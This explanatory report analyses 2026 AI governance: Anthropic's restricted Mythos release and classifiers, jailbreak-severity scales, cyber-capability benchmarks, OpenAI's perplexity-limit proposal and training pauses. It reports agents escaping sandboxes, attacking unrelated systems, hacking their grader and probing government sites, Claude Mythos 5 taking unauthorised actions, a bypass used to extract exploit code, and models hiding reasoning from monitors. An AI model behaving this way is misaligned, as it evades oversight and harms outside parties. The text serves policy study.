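On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went on general sale with new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards against hacking removed, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

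Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that detect three kinds of request. When they flag one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told.

- Cybersecurity, including exploiting flaws and other steps in an attack, such as moving from one machine to the next.
- Biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons, but now redirected most requests in these fields. One reason was that the new models had beaten specialised software at predicting how a genetic change would affect a virus's shell.
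- Distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past a classifier should still reach only harmless material. The buffer below a capability threshold works the same way. The substitution happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but biologists and security staff were presumably affected far more often.

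Anthropic justified the release by saying its safeguards were now robust enough. Outsiders competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to spot attacks spread over many requests.

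### Three days on sale

On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

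Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

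Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposed scale, severity depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak scores low on added ability if weaker public models can already do the same thing. Measuring marginal risk in this way is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a given jailbreak will look less serious as public models improve.

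### How soon others caught up

The most useful common test is The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No staff defend the network, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

| Available from | Model | Who could use it | Complete attacks | Time since 7 April |
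|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 3 of 10, and 6 of 10 for a newer version | None |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in a later test | 23 days |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Anyone, with weights to follow | 1 of 10 | 100 days |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | Anyone | 3 of 10 on a newer network, where Mythos 5 managed 2 | About seven months |

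Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first GPT-5.5 result and concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 also scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. But in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version of Mythos Preview was ahead again. It also completed a second, harder simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's measurements imply that GPT-5.5 was three to four months behind in writing exploits, so the 23 days apply only to some of the abilities that worried Anthropic.

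Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not caught up in July. A model with a 30 per cent chance of completing each attack would still complete at most one in ten about 15 per cent of the time, so the network test alone leaves some doubt, but the exploit tests are clearer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, tested models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

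AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the next version did catch up. The two models differed by one success in ten attempts, which means little, and they did about equally well on AISI's other new networks. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 at least as capable as Mythos Preview in most cases, so open-weight models probably reached Mythos Preview's level by November. That seven-month delay is consistent with AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

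### Was that long enough to repair anything?

Researchers who find a software flaw conventionally give the developer up to 90 days before publishing the details. If a fix comes sooner, they usually wait about 45 more days for users to install it. Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainer fixed it in two weeks. The 45 days would end on 5 June, four days before Fable 5 went on sale. A flaw reported on 22 May and fixed just as quickly would be safe to publish on 20 July, after the launch of Kimi K3 but well before an open-weight model matched Mythos.

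The head start was therefore long enough for software such as Firefox, whose developers could act within weeks. It was too short for most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. Seven months after the launch, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight. A longer restriction would have helped maintainers only if they also had more people to check reports and write fixes. At their summer and autumn pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

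Defenders did not need exclusive access to a model to do useful work. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, companies used the tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Withholding Mythos Preview helped mainly by preventing attackers from using it to write exploits while defenders fixed flaws.

### What rivals did

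OpenAI did not restrict GPT-5.5 the way Anthropic restricted Mythos. On the day AISI published its results, Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already generally available. The public version had safeguards, which the government testers had switched off to measure the model's full ability. An attacker would have had to get around these safeguards, so GPT-5.5's release did not make Anthropic's restriction pointless. OpenAI later strengthened its safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

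Google joined Project Glasswing at the launch and helped with the scale for rating jailbreaks. Moonshot departed furthest from restricted access by publishing the weights of its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Anthropic's restriction could delay the release of such a model only by making Claude harder to copy, which was one purpose of the distillation classifier.

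Developers did not generally race to release unprotected models, but no rival gave up sales of a comparable model to support Anthropic's restriction. OpenAI's customers could buy similar help with security for most of the nine weeks when Anthropic's ordinary customers could not.

### Was Mythos exceptional?

The prominent security expert Bruce Schneier accused journalists of repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He added in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from its user. In June, he called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, and objected that almost nobody had fixed the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding details.

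He has a good case about finding flaws, where the evidence that Mythos Preview was exceptional is weak. The evidence is stronger for exploiting them. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used tests on which the leading models were close to the maximum score, which hid the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Harder tests published in May showed the difference. Anthropic had supported the development of two of those tests, but the British and American governments have since used one of them. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

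Anthropic's figures exaggerate the danger somewhat. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings of software flaws with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but Anthropic's own results from May show a similar pattern. When reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent were serious. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202, which makes the programme's results harder for outsiders to verify.

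### Who gained from the restriction

Glasswing gave Anthropic publicity and a reason to work closely with some of the world's largest technology companies. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, because it was giving away its own product. Anthropic may also have had too little computing power to serve the public in April. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it limited how long subscribers could use the model without paying extra and promised to restore full access when it had the capacity.

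But Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of general sales while a rival sold something similar, and it doubled its team working on these safeguards by reassigning staff in the month before the launch. A company interested only in publicity could have announced the same partnerships and sold the model to everyone. The restriction's commercial benefits make it weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, but they may make other companies more willing to copy it.

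Defenders outside the programme complained that a small hospital or software company faces the same attackers as a bank but could not get Mythos Preview. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned of a growing divide between "haves and have-nots", because Mythos 5 required both Anthropic's approval and a large budget. Customers outside the programme still benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs software they use, but they get no such help with software they wrote themselves.

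Anthropic widened access in several steps. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and shared its scanning tools with qualifying customers who used its public models. In October it replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. In June, however, the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return first to a set of American organisations. Partners abroad had to wait, although they often maintain software that Americans also use.

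### A judgement made at the time

No written threshold required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Its scaling policy did not cover cyberattacks, and its announcement of Glasswing cited no capability level. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had amended the policy to clarify that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to. In June it wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but it was describing its assessment of the models rather than a threshold it had set in advance.

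Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview although it had no written threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI had one and released GPT-5.5 to the public. Anthropic relied on its judgement, so it could respond to a danger that its policy did not cover.

The weakness of relying on judgement was clearer when Anthropic decided to end the restriction. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and eighteen days later it released one. It published a lot of evidence that its safeguards had improved, but it had never specified how many hours of failed attacks would be enough, or whether partial success by government testers should delay the launch. The US government evidently had a stricter standard, since it stopped access three days after the release because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor.

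## OpenAI's proposal for common limits on prediction error

Anthropic alone decided when to start and stop restricting Claude Mythos Preview. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later proposed a limit that rival developers would share. They would measure how well their models predict unseen text, and commit not to pass an agreed level until they had made a concrete advance in monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next limit.

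His example of such an advance was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. His earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) had warned that OpenAI could rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. He left it to a future industry standard to specify the level of the first limit and the exact achievement that would lift it.

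### What log-perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100 per cent, 0.69 if it was 50 per cent, and 2.30 if it was 10 per cent. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of these losses over the whole text, so lower is better.

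Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. It expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, about 2.7 for a log-perplexity of 0.99 and about 2.1 for 0.76.

A difference of a few hundredths in average loss has a large effect because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. On a passage of 100 tokens, a model with an average loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 55 times as high as a model at 0.80. Better prediction also allows better compression, since a program can use short codes for the tokens it expects. A thousand tokens take about 1,430 bits to store at a loss of 0.99 and about 1,100 at 0.76. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor and thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression.

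OpenAI measures prediction error on base models, before post-training. It uses part of its own codebase that it has kept out of the training data, because a model that had seen the code could recall it instead of predicting it.

Loss has advantages as the basis for a gate. Tests of particular abilities stop being useful once models approach perfect scores, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Loss also does not depend on how skilfully testers prompt the model. A developer can monitor it during a training run and stop at the limit, before anyone has used the model or found out what it can do.

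### What OpenAI published

Pachocki's essay links specific levels of prediction error to abilities, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists these pairs. The third column shows each level as the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Chance given to the right token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37 per cent | Fluent conversation, and the first ChatGPT |
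| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40 per cent | Useful written reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Over 45 per cent | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47 per cent | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

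When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could have a similar burst of advances as early as 2027 and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep pace.

The 0.68 to 0.70 window is an extrapolation. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear there, and says that developers may not be testing for them today. OpenAI learned what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do by building one. The limit is therefore based on prediction error rather than on anything a model can do, so it isn't a capability threshold in the usual sense. Like a speed limit, it applies to everyone, whether or not harm is likely in a particular case.

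OpenAI's chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining still brings gains. But loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, which a limit on loss would hardly have affected.

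### How much warning a limit would give

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out the internal model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, since each further improvement normally takes a larger multiple of computing power.

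The difference matters a lot to anyone negotiating a limit. The table shows how long a developer at 0.76 would take to reach each end of Pachocki's window. The middle row uses the average rate over the roughly four years it took to fall from 0.99 to 0.76.

| Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the rate before February 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
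| 0.058, the average since GPT-3.5 | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

At the recent rate, rival companies would have less than five months to agree on a measure, a limit and a monitoring milestone before one of them reached the top of the window. Monitoring research would have to produce results in about the same time for no company to have to wait.

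The recent rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that explains the sudden fall, the average rate is a better guide than the latest one, and the warning time is about a year. Too few models are recent enough to fall on the steep line to settle this. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

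Broader measures of ability, such as Epoch AI's index, show no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use several tokens of output, which a measure of single-token prediction would miss.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go, which makes any limit harder to interpret. Even a perfect model could not predict some of what programmers write, such as the names they choose for variables. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same fall would remove only 17 per cent. Pachocki himself warns that near the lowest possible loss, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability.

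### The same passage in 25 pieces or 33

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so they can get different average errors per token for equally good predictions. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100-character passage.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 25 | 33 |
| Average loss per token | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Total loss on the passage | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Loss per character | 0.25 | 0.25 |
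| Distance from a limit of 0.70 per token | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Both models give the whole passage almost the same probability, but Lab B seems close to the limit and Lab A seems far from it. Lab A could cut its loss per character to 0.175 before reaching the limit, whereas Lab B would have to stop at 0.231.

On the day the essay appeared, David Manheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that this would work against Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Any fixed limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. Manheim acknowledged that the wording allowed for an adjustment, but still thought that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a common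 rule needed changing to be fair.

OpenAI's staff are right that it is simple to remove the effect of token length by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes. Token length may also distort OpenAI's own record. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, the loss per token would have risen for equally good predictions, hiding some of the progress after GPT-4.

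Choosing the test text is a harder problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so even prediction error per character would depend partly on what each company's programmers had written. A neutral evaluator could solve this by running every company's models on the same newly written code, keeping it secret, and replacing it before it leaked into training data. The evaluator would need to run an older model on each new set to check that it was about as hard as the last.

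Companies could instead limit how far each of them may reduce its loss from its own starting point. A percentage limit works better than an absolute one because a 10 per cent fall in loss per token is also a 10 per cent fall per character, whatever the length of the tokens. But such a limit would preserve the leader's advantage, so a company that was behind would have good reason to refuse.

### Kaplan's reply

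Within two weeks, Jared Kaplan (2026), co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the curve starts with Claude 1 and ends with recent internal models. Kaplan cautioned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but said loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

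His main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures he used to show this. The figures combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's capability index, which, like Epoch's, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
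| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same prediction error, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on capability because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical prediction errors scored 130, 133 and 140. A common limit of 0.90 on prediction error would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

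Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are therefore a stronger objection to a limit on loss alone than to one that also covers the finished model, although nobody could check the finished model until training ended.

Kaplan also argued that if developers cannot improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained to achieve a high score can learn to get it in ways its developers did not want. Pachocki had described a similar danger in *An Alien Mind*, where he wrote that even a model whose reasoning seems well behaved can learn to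 bend that reasoning if developers train it hard enough on very difficult goals.

The same essay contains what is probably the best argument for limiting pretraining in particular. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they do not write out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning sees less of what the model is doing. Reinforcement learning may give a model worse motives, but some of the resulting behaviour remains visible in its written reasoning, provided developers have not trained the model to make that reasoning look good. A limit on loss until monitoring improves therefore makes sense as a way to protect OpenAI's current monitoring method, even if it is a poor limit on ability.

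### Reasons to score badly

Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would gain if their models did slightly worse. Kaplan warned that a company could change its figure by rearranging its training or altering the format of the test. For example, it might hold back some of its best code until after the official measurement and call the rest of the work post-training. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought a company could easily raise its model's perplexity with little damage to the abilities that matter. Manheim answered that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, though a company could easily sabotage its model's predictions on a known set of texts. A secret test set would help with that, but not with the timing of the measurement.

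*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's worry that companies could also spend the wait developing better training methods. If a limit of 0.70 held for nine months while methods improved as fast as they have since February, the first big training run after the limit lifted could take the loss straight to about 0.58, skipping a range of values that nobody had studied. Progress would probably be slower without large runs to learn from, but developers would still need to agree on the second limit before they lifted the first. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, because that restrains research as well as finished models. He also doubted that anyone would soon be able to show that resuming was safe.

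The leading company would reach a common limit first and give up the most. On a common scale, a rival with a prediction error of 0.80 is about three months behind a leader at 0.76 if both improve at the recent rate. If reaching the monitoring milestone took longer than three months, the rival would catch up in pretraining while the leader waited, and the two would then compete mainly on reinforcement learning. OpenAI has already accepted a smaller disadvantage by publishing its prediction error, which Pachocki acknowledged gives competitors a clearer view of its position.

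As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint would depend on each company finding out soon enough if another had cheated. But a company measures its loss on internal models with its own code, so it could pass the limit months before anyone outside knew. In September Pachocki wrote that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards, but according to The Rupture Brief his November essay includes no outside checks. Kaplan's reply includes two, evaluators working inside the companies and independent testers. He also suggested that regulators' attention might discourage manipulation.

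Kaplan wants developers to track several measures rather than set a single limit on loss. These include overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He said Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. Measuring research speed would address the danger that worries both companies most, but Anthropic still finds its own threshold for it difficult to apply.

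## Delays and waiting periods at Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026

A developer that keeps a model from the public can still use it inside the company, including to build the next model. METR's researchers thought help from AI was much of the reason Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A gate on public release would not slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems that then do the same. No model can yet do this without human help, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks one could in the near future.

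In June, Anthropic argued that a pause in frontier development would give policymakers and safety researchers time to prepare, but that no company could manage the risk alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm* (2026). Over the next six months, Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their own work anyway.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running models, and attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. People call this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after one of the targets. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A rule about public release would not have prevented the escape.

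OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, both because of the incident and because of early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

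OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many research jobs involving Astra remained stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety work. Monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored, so with a fixed supply OpenAI could run only about 83 per cent as much work with monitoring as without it. OpenAI had previously left some training runs and other uses of tools unmonitored. Staff now had to investigate the most serious alarms within 30 minutes, and were expected to stop the activity unless they could show that the alarm was false.

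OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, covering training, testing and tool use for its newest models. Beijing Business Today (2026) reported that an agent searching for information had found a gap in a sandbox's internet filtering and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) also describes agents probing government websites. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than July's, but it abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. ChatGPT and the API kept running normally.

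The second escape is a reason to doubt that a company can tell in advance how long a pause needs to be. OpenAI had spent two weeks of August improving its security, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements were insufficient. Faster detection still helped, because it gave staff a chance to intervene before an agent did much damage.

Three days after announcing the September pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies make. OpenAI called that standard aspirational and was still working on a framework for it.

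### Anthropic's quieter pause

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have swapped roles, and that both were preparing to go public.

Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning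 to its old job.

Both companies were therefore slowing down at around the same time, but a rival relying on Anthropic's public statements in mid-August would probably have thought only OpenAI was. In a trust problem, such a mistake makes restraint harder to sustain.

### What Amodei announced in November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced further delays at Anthropic, affecting three stages of a model's development and use.

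| Step | What Anthropic holds back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | After 14 days, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, planned for November | In January at the earliest, and later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When safety and security measures have kept up with development |

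*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. The release pause described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) applies to new models, so Claude Fable 5.2 remains on sale.

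Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came mainly from the teams that build its models. This partly addresses Kaplan's worry that limits on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, because Anthropic moved people out of reinforcement learning too.

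Amodei presented all of these steps as voluntary, so Anthropic could act without first deciding whether its models had crossed its ambiguous threshold for AI research. But voluntary steps are easy to reverse, and Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause only nine months earlier. Amodei said he hoped to formalise the new steps over time.

The 14-day wait is unusual because it depends on the calendar rather than on a test. An outside evaluator could check it by comparing the date Anthropic finished training a model with the date staff first used it for research on more capable ones. It is harder to define a new frontier model. Developers improve existing models continually, so a company could call a large advance an update, or use an unfinished version for research before the wait began. The rule also lets staff use the model for other work, so it does little to prevent an escape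 like the one at OpenAI.

### How a short wait slows self-improvement

Amodei wants a waiting period to stop recursive self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". Suppose a developer needs 128 days to build a better model with help from its current one, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. The table shows how long each round takes if the developer must wait before using each new model. For simplicity, we assume no research happens during the wait.

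| Round | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 days | 142 days | 188 days | 218 days |
| 2 | 64 | 78 | 124 | 154 |
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 92 | 122 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 76 | 106 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 | 68 | 98 |
| All five | 248 | 318 | 548 | 698 |

The 14-day wait lengthens the first round by only 11 per cent but almost triples the length of the last. It therefore has the largest effect when models are improving fastest and staff would otherwise have the least time to study each one before the next arrived. A 60-day wait would keep even the fifth round longer than two months.

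Real waits would slow progress less than this, because researchers could continue with the previous model. A 14-day wait would set them back about two and a half days if the new model would make them 20 per cent faster, and a week if it would double their speed. The company therefore loses more progress as the danger that the wait is meant to control increases. It gives up little by adopting a short wait now, but has more reason to abandon it later.

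Large training runs also take weeks or months, so the rounds could not shorten quite as quickly as in the table unless developers found much faster ways to train models or improved them mainly after pretraining.

### The law Amodei wants

Amodei recommends a law that would make companies, including Anthropic's competitors, wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. The law would also block the training or deployment of models that had reached certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not improved to match. This is much closer to the original idea of gating by capability than Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

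His other proposals would give outsiders more of the information needed to enforce these limits. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as staff. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic promised in September to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies, encouraged others to take similar steps.

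Evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing a waiting period, because a company could break it without the public noticing. An evaluator at one company reassures its rivals, but that company can trust its rivals only if they have evaluators too.

Amodei wants companies to remain open to lawsuits for harm they cause, even if they comply with the law. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

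The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives some idea of how competition affects what Anthropic will do alone. A developer can reasonably support a long wait that binds everyone but choose a much shorter one when its rivals are free to continue, so the difference doesn't necessarily make Amodei inconsistent.

### How much of a lead six weeks could cost

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. The table compares the delays with his figures, with "a few months" counted as three.

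| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15 per cent | 8 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Six weeks | 46 per cent | 23 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 60 days | 66 per cent | 33 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 90 days | 99 per cent | 49 per cent | 25 per cent |

These shares are calculated as if a delay stops all progress, which overstates the loss from both of Anthropic's steps. A company can improve its existing models while it postpones pretraining, and the 14-day wait only limits which model researchers can use. Six weeks is still long enough to matter in a close race. A 90-day halt could use up nearly all of a three-month lead, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law before Anthropic waits that long.

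Anthropic may not have had a lead to give up, since GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Scores on that index had recently risen by about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. A company that fell behind by that much could still compete, though it might lose some customers who always want the best model.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can survive pauses of this length. It launched Astra in September, after its August pause, and was level with Anthropic again in November. But Anthropic, its closest rival, was not going at full speed either, because it had stopped some training over the summer. Moonshot kept advancing, and by November its Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking.

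There is no clear sign that any competitor sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused. An effect would be hard to detect because companies were already working as fast as they could on many projects that each take months to produce a model. In early December, Anthropic's November delays were only days old. The strongest version of the objection, that a company will lose its competitive position if it waits alone, therefore remains untested.

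### The rise in Anthropic's shares

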